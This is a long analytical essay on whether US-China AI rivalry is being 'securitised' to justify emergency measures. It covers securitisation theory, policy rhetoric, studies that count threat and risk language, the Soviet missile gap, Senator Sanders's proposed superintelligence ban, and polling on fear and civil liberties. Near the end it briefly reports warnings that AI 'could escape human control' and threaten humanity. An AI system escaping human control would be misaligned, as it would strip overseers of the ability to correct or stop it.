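# Securitising AI development: can a great-power threat justify emergency measures in democracies?

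## What it means to treat AI as a security emergency

In the study of international relations, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures it would normally reject. Politicians, company executives and analysts, above all in the United States, now often talk about competition with China over artificial intelligence (AI) in this way. They argue that the country that builds the most capable systems first could dominate the other, and that a democracy that falls behind might not stay free. A government that persuades people of this can ask for powers over AI companies, researchers and citizens that it would struggle to get in the name of industrial policy.

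The concept dates from the end of the Cold War. Security scholars had mostly studied armies and borders, and a newer generation wanted to include poverty, migration and the environment. Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that calling pollution a security problem evokes threat and defence and gives the state a leading role, and that "this is not always an improvement". He asked instead what people are doing when they use the word "security". Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde turned that question into a method for telling securitised issues from merely political ones in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They and their colleagues became known as the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where Buzan and Wæver worked.

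### The claim and its acceptance

The process begins when a securitising actor, usually a minister, a general or another influential figure, declares that something may not survive. The thing supposedly in danger, such as a state, an economy or a democratic order, is called the referent object. The actor claims that there is little time and that the normal rules are too weak or too slow to save it, then asks for extraordinary measures. So far this is only a securitising move. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the issue becomes securitised when the relevant audience accepts both the danger and the need for the measures. Desecuritisation returns the issue to budgets, legislation and public argument.

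Wæver argued that a threat to a state's existence comes before every other question because a state that no longer exists cannot decide anything else. Normal politics consists largely of weighing one good against another, and a claim that survival is at stake suspends that weighing. Wæver also borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something rather than describing it, such as "I do" at a wedding. Likewise, an official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The people who hold power also decide what counts as a security problem, and Wæver saw no easy way to stop them from using the label for their own ends.

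Audience acceptance is the weakest part of the theory. Buzan and his co-authors required only that the claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the field, collects complaints from several scholars, Wæver among them, that the audience needs a better definition. One researcher proposed treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. There is also usually more than one audience. Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 separates moral support from a formal mandate. Tony Blair failed to win over the public, but he won the vote he needed in Parliament. For AI, the decisive audience may be even smaller, because an agency that already has the legal authority it wants doesn't need a vote and may only have to persuade the executives of a few companies.

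Neither the claim of a threat nor its acceptance shows whether the threat is real. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had a ready stock of weapons of mass destruction, but no such stock existed. People can also under-react. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet governments have suspended civil rights and built large surveillance programmes in response to terrorism, not traffic. Some critics of the Copenhagen School, which generally favours desecuritisation, think climate change is so dangerous that governments should securitise it. So a finding that American officials have securitised AI would not show that they are exaggerating the danger. The theory explains how an emergency comes about politically, but whether one is warranted is a moral question, for which the security theorist Rita Floyd has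 proposed criteria.

### Security without an emergency

Didier Bigo and other scholars of the Paris School think the Copenhagen account is wrong about where security policy comes from. In their view, police forces, border agencies and intelligence services produce it day by day with their databases and procedures, often with no dramatic speech and no mention of survival. Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010), in *Security Practices*, object that the Copenhagen School concentrates on what professional politicians say and neglects the technical, material and historical conditions that make their words effective.

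In *The Politics of Insecurity* (2006), Huysmans gives the example of a five-year plan that the British Home Office announced in July 2004. Its priorities included more community support officers, electronic tagging, electronic surveillance at borders and ports, and lower asylum costs. Listing asylum alongside policing measures was enough to make it look like a policing matter, without anyone having to call asylum seekers a threat. Similarly, Tugba Basaran argues that governments have often used ordinary statutes to set up exceptional arrangements, such as the waiting zones inside airports. If she is right, the presence or absence of openly exceptional measures is a poor test of whether securitisation has happened.

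Applied to AI, the Paris approach focuses on export licensing, security vetting for laboratory staff, government testing of models and procurement rules. Officials could tighten all of these for years without anyone telling the public that the nation's survival was at stake.

*Moving Forward Together* (Bourbeau, 2014) argues that a theory of exceptional moments cannot explain why security practices persist between them. A theory of routine has trouble explaining sudden change and gives little guidance on which bureaucratic habits count as security. Bourbeau suggests two ways to combine the theories. A dramatic claim may start the process, and routine then entrenches it. Or officials may build the routine first, out of public view, and politicians make the dramatic claim later to legitimise it. Both sequences are plausible for AI, and they call for different safeguards. In the first, opponents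 can fight a measure when the claim is made and the measure is put to a vote. In the second, opponents start late because the measures are already in place before politicians publicly argue for them.

### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Much talk about AI and security makes no claim about survival. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analyse American texts using a scheme of three framings, and place most of the texts under threat or risk. They adapt the scheme from Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues' *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (2024).

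| Framing | What the speaker describes | What the speaker proposes | What the framing permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to the existence of something valued | Defence against an outside danger | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and more resilience | Precautions, including safety margins |
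| Ordinary politics | Something government can measure and adjust | The most useful balance with other goods | Trade-offs |

The same policy can appear in every row. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report on their training processes and evaluation results. (Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Treated as ordinary politics, this reporting duty resembles what regulators already expect of drug makers and the aviation industry, a comparison that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw. Legislators would weigh the cost of the paperwork against the value of the information, companies would lobby over the threshold, and a later government might raise the threshold or drop the duty.

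An official who thinks in terms of risk would start from conditions that might lead to harm, such as the possibility that a future model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody would have to show that any particular model is dangerous. The official could set the reporting threshold well below the point where experts expect trouble, as a safety margin. The official would also want the reports to continue indefinitely, since this kind of risk never quite goes away.

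Suppose the official instead describes China as an adversary about to steal or overtake American models. The reports might then go to a security agency, in secret and at short notice, and the agency might claim the power to act on them without a hearing. A stronger measure would be a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every model above some level of capability. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such a system would probably require prior securitisation, whereas reporting alone would not.

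The wording of a measure is a weak guide to its politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read Biden's order as written mainly in the language of risk, and think its reporting duty would fit easily within normal politics. They prefer risk language to threat language, which prolongs a sense of crisis and strengthens surveillance and control, and they see it as a step on the way back to ordinary politics. But they admit that risk language spreads a low, diffuse insecurity that people come to regard as normal and that has no natural stopping point.

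### When humanity is the thing in danger

A state is only one possible referent object. Buzan and Wæver's article *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009) uses the term macrosecuritisation for larger-scale claims, in which one overarching danger brings together many smaller security claims. With AI, the referent object of such claims is usually humanity. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a widely circulated example, a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

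Claims about threats to all of humanity have trouble finding an audience. States and similar groups can easily cast each other as threats, and a clearly defined rival strengthens a group's sense of itself, but humanity has no such rival. In 1995 Wæver wrote that no tradition of thinking about security existed outside the state. No government speaks for humanity either, so a global claim depends on agreement among the major powers. Nathan Sears, whose doctoral research covered earlier attempts to securitise dangers to humanity, concluded that they failed mainly because the great powers put their own rivalry first.

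The national and global claims can lead to opposite policies. Slowing down and sharing safety research with China look sensible if advanced AI endangers everyone, but reckless if China is the danger. A government that takes the national view is likely to militarise the technology and spend heavily to win. Its rival cannot tell whether these steps are defensive, so it responds in kind, a pattern scholars call a security dilemma. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe an extreme case in which one state attacks another's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead.

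They also describe cases where a country protects everybody by acting in its own interest. A government afraid of biological attacks at home might make its developers limit what their models can do in biology. Security rules meant to stop China from copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would also stop terrorists from copying them. And the United States ended its biological weapons programme to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire such weapons, before states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Only the last case has happened, and it is an imperfect precedent. The United States arguably lost little military advantage by giving up biological weapons, and few officials in Washington or Beijing believe the same is true of AI.

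Still, the examples support Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells' conclusion that the choice of referent object matters less than the danger a government has in mind and the measures it takes. A government worried about engineered pathogens, or about losing control of AI systems, has much more to discuss with its rival than one that mainly wants to win the race.

### Declared emergencies and ordinary laws

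In law, an emergency begins with a formal declaration, which gives a government powers it does not otherwise have. In securitisation theory, emergency measures are acts that most people would find unacceptable without a grave threat. They need no declaration, and a legislature can authorise them in an ordinary statute after ministers have defended it on security grounds. A legal emergency can also involve no such measures, as when American presidents declare national emergencies to impose fairly routine financial sanctions.

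The reporting duty that Biden imposed falls somewhere between ordinary regulation and emergency action. It could pass for ordinary regulation, and he declared no emergency to impose it, but he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

An emergency declaration has a date, a legal basis that a court can examine and, at least on paper, an end. But an ordinary law passed because of fear of a rival stays in force until the legislature repeals it, unless it includes an expiry date.

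Treating AI as a security emergency is a process with several stages, and it can stop early. Someone claims that rivalry over AI threatens survival, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the government can gain legal powers through a declaration or ordinary legislation. Courts and legislators may then review how the government uses those powers, which may end or remain in force when the danger passes. Whether the government was justified is a separate question at each stage, and justification at one stage does not establish it at the next.

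## How AI rivalry came to be described as a threat to survival

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans began to talk about losing a race. At first they worried mainly about commercial and military advantage. Talk of survival became prominent later, mostly among executives and independent writers, while official documents more often referred to leadership or dominance. The difference matters in judging whether AI has been securitised, because a country can lose its lead in an industry and still survive.

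### From market share to the free world

The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon ran a sponsored article comparing the contest with the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical 2026 history. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to compete. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, would match people at most kinds of thinking.) One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

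Technology companies used the claim to resist regulation. When Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 about the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, a photographer captured his notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology firms, traces the argument through later fights over antitrust and privacy law. In 2021 an industry lobby group argued that a set of House antitrust bills threatened national security, and twelve former senior defence officials argued similarly in a letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the big technology companies.

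Defence contractors wanted money rather than exemptions. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The increase is some evidence that the Pentagon accepted these claims, although AI improved so much in those years that the request might have grown anyway.

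The National Security Commission on AI turned the claim into a set of policy proposals. Congress had created the commission to advise it and the president, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," the commissioners wrote in 2021. They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. They also called the concentration of AI in a few large firms a threat to American competitiveness. AI Now points out that the bills that followed raised spending but did little about concentration, which suited the large firms.

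In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles: AGI might come soon, it might arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first might gain a lead that nobody could reverse. Together they imply that the race is about survival rather than advantage, because the loser would never catch up.

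Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that argument at length in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise AGI's importance, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy capacity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells interpret the free world as the essay's referent object, with the United States standing in for it. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up AGI development.

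### The claim since 2025

The second Trump administration kept the language of a race but used it to argue for less regulation. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched some of the leading American ones. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order because it had "hamstrung" American companies.

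In March 2025, companies sent the US government their proposals for its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes several of them. OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's document, including at least one in every policy proposal, even the one for looser copyright rules on training data. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that developers short of energy might move abroad. But it also asked for a larger government role, with agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system.

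The administration published the plan in July 2025. Its first line describes a race to achieve "global dominance" in AI. It proposes to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, speed up data centre construction, and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

Some officials in the administration did not think AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. Losing that contest would leave the United States with less money and influence, but it's hard to see how it would end American democracy.

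Because people disagree about what winning means, they can cite the AI race in support of opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Official statements in 2026 were also mostly about leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

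### What counting words can show

Two studies measure this language more systematically. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts from American government bodies, from technical organisations and experts, and from CNN and the New York Times. They tagged passages with 30 codes and counted how often each appeared.

| Code | Times applied |
|---|---|
| Security | 1,367 |
| Risk | 1,135 |
| Militarization | 575 |
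| Regulation | 457 |
| Threat | 383 |
| Adversary | 255 |

Risk appears about three times as often as threat overall, but speakers differ widely. In Biden's 2023 order, "regulation" accounts for 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" for 1.60%. In the report of the National Security Commission on AI, which refers to China 696 times, the figures are 3.34% and 10.67%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the commission's 2019 interim report, so these numbers may not hold for the better-known final report. They suspect that the party in power also matters, because most of the threat-oriented documents date from Trump's first term, but they consider the evidence inconclusive.

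Counts like these partly measure what a document is about. An even higher share of military language, 43.7%, comes from a briefing on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which explains issues to legislators and does not campaign. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction adds almost nothing to the totals because it is a single sentence, yet Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as a threat claim about all of humanity.

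Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. For each set of texts, they built a network linking terms that appeared within the same 15-word window. The best-connected terms were "risk" in the American network, "high risk" in the European one, and *anquan*, which means both safety and security, in the Chinese one.

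Guo and Zhang then scored how strongly other words were associated with "safety". The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for words that appear together only as often as chance would predict. The most strongly associated word was "health" in the European texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242). They conclude that the three governments use similar words for different things: certifying a product in Europe, managing an engineering problem in the United States, and protecting social order in China.

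The American result is weaker than it looks, because the strongest link in the network seems to rest on a single mention of "robustness". The word occurs in only 15 windows, and because the windows overlap, one mention falls into 15 of them. The European link between safety and health, by contrast, rests on hundreds of shared windows. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts record how governments intend to govern, which may differ from what officials do.

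Neither method can show whether anyone accepted the claim. A word count measures what speakers say, but evidence of acceptance comes from votes, budgets and compliance. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. They made the same argument throughout, but the ban never became law.

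### The case that the threat is real

The case is strongest for military and cyber uses, where it doesn't depend on AGI. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* reviewed 62 publications and collected the arguments. Most AI is useful to both civilians and armies, and software is harder to keep inside a territory than a missile. China's army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". The American political scientist Michael Horowitz has warned that the United States could repeat the mistake of Britain's Royal Navy, which took its superiority for granted and fell behind on aircraft carriers. The FBI considers China the biggest security threat in this field because of its AI-enabled hacking and spying.

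The argument about a lasting lead goes further. If the most capable AI systems speed up research on weapons, hacking and AI itself, the country that has them improves faster than its rivals, and a head start of a few months grows. If that country is an autocracy, no election or independent court can limit what its leaders do with the lead, and automated surveillance makes them harder to remove. Every step is uncertain, but a democracy that waited for proof might get it too late to respond, so a government could reasonably act on a fairly low probability.

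In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published new evidence about Chinese conduct in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The agencies recognise it as a legitimate technique, but they accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of breaching the terms of use of models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini by sending them millions of requests since at least late 2024, partly through proxies that hide who is asking. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, say it saves a great deal of time and money, and think the Chinese government probably knew.

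If the agencies are right, an American lead is easier to copy than it appeared, and controls on chip exports cannot fully protect it. But a company that relies mainly on copying needs another company's work to copy, so distillation explains how Chinese developers stay close behind but is much weaker evidence about whether they could take and keep the lead. The agencies also describe the harm in modest terms, as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", and recommend defensive steps that organisations can take.

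### How strong is China, and what does it want?

Several authors whom He and Heeks reviewed think commentators exaggerate China's strength. In 2020 American firms with AI patents were worth more than six times as much as Chinese ones. In one count of notable AI models, 61 were American and 15 were Chinese. A 2024 index of how ready governments are for AI ranked the United States first and China 23rd.

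The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, however, fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, according to figures Abiri cites from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. All these numbers are old by the standards of the field. The argument is so hard to settle because China can be far behind in money but close behind in capability, which lets each side quote accurate figures.

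Abiri concludes that no lead lasts long enough to be worth giving up safety rules for. The same evidence counts against the fear of a permanent Chinese lead. People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly would answer that past rates of catching up are a poor guide to a period in which AI does most of the research. They may be right, but their case then rests on a forecast that no measurement of today's gap can confirm or refute.

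It is also unclear whether China is racing towards AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require.

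President Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology and told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. Abiri notes that Beijing's internal debates are closed, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive versions of its rules. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, but the absence of evidence is a poor reason to assume that one exists. The public record supports the view that China's leaders want to be strong in AI, including military AI, but gives much less support to the view that they are urgently seeking a decisive and permanent lead.

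### Speakers who profit

Many people who warn about China would gain from what they recommend. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Some observers cited by He and Heeks accuse Schmidt of warning Washington about China while pursuing investments in the Chinese AI industry. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes another financial motive. The largest American cloud companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, and investors increasingly doubt that this spending will earn a return. If governments see it as part of national security, they will feel pressure to prevent a market collapse.

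A motive doesn't make a claim false. Someone who believed that the free world depended on data centres might well invest in them, and even some of the critics in He and Heeks's review accept that part of the rhetoric reflects genuine belief. Executives have not always argued against regulation either. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that by September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were all calling for more government oversight while Trump resisted. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that they talk about China only to escape rules, though large firms can also benefit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The conflicts of interest do justify demanding evidence from people with less at stake.

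### The missile gap

Such evidence can be hard to get, as Americans learned in the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence estimates soon allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about missiles he didn't have. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, produced some of the highest estimates. Senator John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused President Dwight Eisenhower of letting a "missile gap" open.

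Eisenhower had reason to doubt it. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no sign of missiles in such numbers. But the flights were secret, so he could not publish the pictures. The flights had also not covered much of the country, so his own analysts could not rule out missiles elsewhere. Voters, journalists and most legislators had to choose between a president who would not show his evidence and critics who relied on alarming estimates.

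Satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had fewer missile launchers than the United States. In September 1961 the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25. Kennedy, who was president by then, still went ahead with a large missile build-up.

Outsiders can check more about AI than they could about Soviet missiles in 1960. DeepSeek, for example, published R1 for anyone to download and test. But some things are roughly as hard to check as the missiles were. Outsiders cannot inspect military systems, stocks of smuggled chips or models that a company has trained but not released. Nor can they easily verify intelligence judgements, such as the one that Beijing probably knew about the distillation campaigns.

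Secrecy can lead outside observers to overestimate or underestimate a rival. Warnings of a missile gap overstated Soviet strength, but the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than most American analysts had expected. The missile gap therefore doesn't prove that warnings about a rival are usually wrong.

### The other emergency

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared in the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He was warning about the technology itself, which he said "could escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that he planned to cite warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, among others.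 In January 2025 Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

The speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, that no vote followed, and that Sanders's bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. So far, the speech is a securitising move that its audience has not accepted, even if polls suggest that many voters share the fear.

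Sanders justified his demands as a precaution. He admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders wants Congress to adopt these exceptional measures through an ordinary statute.

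The ban would cover much of what the commission on China wanted to build with a new Manhattan Project. The two camps disagree almost as much about infrastructure. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed an immediate halt to AI data centres until Congress had passed strong safeguards, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's Senate office.

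| | If China is the danger | If the technology is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| What might be lost | American leadership, or the free world | Humanity |
| AGI | Build it first | Ban it |
| Data centres | Build them faster | Stop until safeguards exist |
| Regulation | Remove barriers and override state laws | Require federal approval before release |
| China | Outpace it | Seek an agreement with it |
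| Chip export controls | Disputed: Anthropic for, Nvidia against | Use them to stop superintelligence anywhere |

Export controls are the one tool that people on both sides might accept, for different reasons.

The same evidence can be used to argue for stopping AI development or for speeding it up. The head of the CIA has described AI models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons", and Sanders used the remark to urge Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to stop development, Common Dreams reported. Someone who feared China more than AI could quote the same remark as a reason to build such models first.

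In spring 2026 Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said legislators who asked for more regulation were falling for Chinese propaganda. Kelly was treating Sanders's remedy as part of the threat, just as Sanders regards the AI race as part of the threat.

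## Whether a foreign threat changes what citizens accept

Most research on how danger affects support for civil liberties is about terrorism, and much of it began after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Researchers found that people who felt more threatened were more willing to accept surveillance, detention without charge and other measures they might normally oppose. Officials who call China a threat to survival may hope for the same reaction. But losing a technological lead is a different danger from a terrorist attack, and there is little evidence that it affects public opinion in the same way.

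### After September 11

Davis and Silver, political scientists at Michigan State University, surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002. For each of several measures, respondents chose between a statement that favoured security and one that favoured civil liberties. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), they reported that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, and that people who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberties away.

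*Negative Liberty*, Davis's later book drawing on the same survey, reports the size of these differences. Respondents who were very concerned about another attack gave the civil-liberties answer on 53% of the items, compared with 69% for those who were not very concerned. After Davis controlled for ideology, trust, race, age and other factors, each step up a four-step scale of concern lowered support by about five points out of 100. His model predicts the civil-liberties answer 67 to 72% of the time for people who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government, and 46 to 50% for people who felt threatened and always trusted it. Davis and Silver concluded that threat has a larger effect on people who trust the government, but in the book's regression that extra effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

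For *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (2005), Huddy, Feldman and colleagues interviewed 1,549 adults between October 2001 and March 2002. They separated perceived threat (concern about future attacks) from anxiety (how often people felt scared or worried). They estimated how much a person's support for antiterrorism policies would rise if their perceived threat went from low to high.

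| Measure or opinion | Share who agreed | Rise from low to high perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| A compulsory national identity card | 56% | 24 points |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | 29% | 23 points |
| Weak antiterrorism laws are a bigger worry than lost liberties | 45% | 20 points |
| Government monitoring of ordinary people's calls and emails | 31% | 16 points |

Anxiety had no significant effect on any of these, and it made people less willing to support military action. Albertson and Gadarian disagree with the first finding, arguing in *Anxious Politics* that anxiety raises support for protective policies, including potentially undemocratic ones.

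A sense of threat led many people to accept security measures, but most measures still lacked majority support. In a survey by Davis and Silver, summarised in Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), 84% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about another attack. Yet 66% opposed government monitoring of phone and email conversations, 77% opposed warrantless searches of suspected terrorists and 82% opposed racial profiling. Majorities did support a national identity card and making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation.

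Some of these opinions changed when challenged. Interviewers told supporters of the indefinite detention of suspected non-citizens that innocent people might be locked up without charge for a very long time, and 42% became less supportive. They told opponents that detention might prevent crimes, and 43% became less opposed. Only 14% of opponents of racial profiling softened their position after a similar challenge. A poll taken before a measure is debated may therefore be a poor guide to what people will accept once the debate starts, and it is much easier to win support for some measures than for others.

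### Whether the link has held up

Later work confirms the link but suggests it is modest. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined 326 studies covering more than 400,000 respondents. The average correlation between terrorism and support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties was 0.164, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variation in people's answers.

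The strength of the link also depends on the method. For conservative attitudes as a whole, which include support for tougher security, the average correlation with threat was 0.158 when researchers measured how threatened people felt, and 0.072 when they compared people before and after a real attack or gave some of them news about one. Personality may explain part of the gap. In the survey by Huddy and colleagues, people with authoritarian views perceived more threat and favoured more restrictions. The researchers adjusted for this, but a single survey can't rule out every trait that might produce both fear and a preference for strong government.

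Repeated attacks do not seem to have reduced the effect. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, in *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, tested whether Western publics had become used to Islamist attacks and found no systematic decline in their reactions after accounting for differences between studies. But the link can fade within a single crisis. Davis followed some of his respondents for about three years, and the correlation between threat and support for civil liberties weakened from −0.24 to −0.13. Trust in government fell faster, from 65% soon after the attacks to 49% by December 2001.

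There are several reasons to doubt that fear of China would work the same way. September 11 was a single, visible attack that killed thousands of people, whereas the AI race has produced forecasts, spying allegations and benchmark scores. *An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shifts* (2025) reports three experiments with 2,395 people, traces the change in attitudes mainly to anger, and finds the change fairly narrow. A warning about a rival's computing capacity may worry people without making them angry. Godefroidt also found weaker effects for non-Islamist terrorism, so the identity of the enemy seems to matter. Few of the studies she collected concern anything like a rival state.

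A government also cannot count on a surge of trust. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) found in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?* that much of the European evidence for such surges came from unusual cases such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo.

### A Chinese threat with three party labels

*Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) is the closest study of China and civil liberties. The polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 3,281 American adults online from 16 to 20 October 2023. All of them read that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War. They also read that China was expanding its economic, military and nuclear power, was spying on American citizens, and could disrupt electric grids and gas pipelines with cyberattacks.

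The three versions of the warning differed only in whether they were attributed to a non-partisan, a Democratic-leaning or a Republican-leaning think tank. Bin Oslan expected people to give up more liberty when the warning came from their own side. He measured six attitudes on a seven-point scale, where 4 is the midpoint and higher numbers mean more support for restriction.

| Proposal | Average, non-partisan source | Change, Democratic source | Change, Republican source |
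|---|---|---|---|
| Support a politician who wants to ban certain social media platforms | 4.32 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Inspect social media content more often | 4.73 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Prosecute Americans who use banned foreign software | 4.30 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Bar citizens with ties to foreign governments from political office | 4.47 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Let the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security | 3.32 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
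| Limit immigration from unfriendly nations such as China | 4.76 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, and the sample was large enough that an average effect of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely on any of the six proposals. People leaned slightly towards restriction on five of them and slightly against the sixth, which would let the president override the court. Its average of 3.32 is still not very low for a proposal that would remove one of the main checks on presidential power.

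Labels that have no effect on average could still move Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so bin Oslan also compared the two parties, leaving out independents. Republicans supported banning platforms more than Democrats did, by 0.64 points when the source was non-partisan and by about 0.2 when it was Democratic. When the text carried either party's label, Republicans were less willing than Democrats to let the authorities inspect social media or the president ignore the Supreme Court.

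Joe Biden was president at the time, and bin Oslan suggests that a party label reminded people who would hold the new powers. The idea is plausible, but he arrived at it after seeing the results, and only three of the twelve differences he tested between the parties' reactions were significant.

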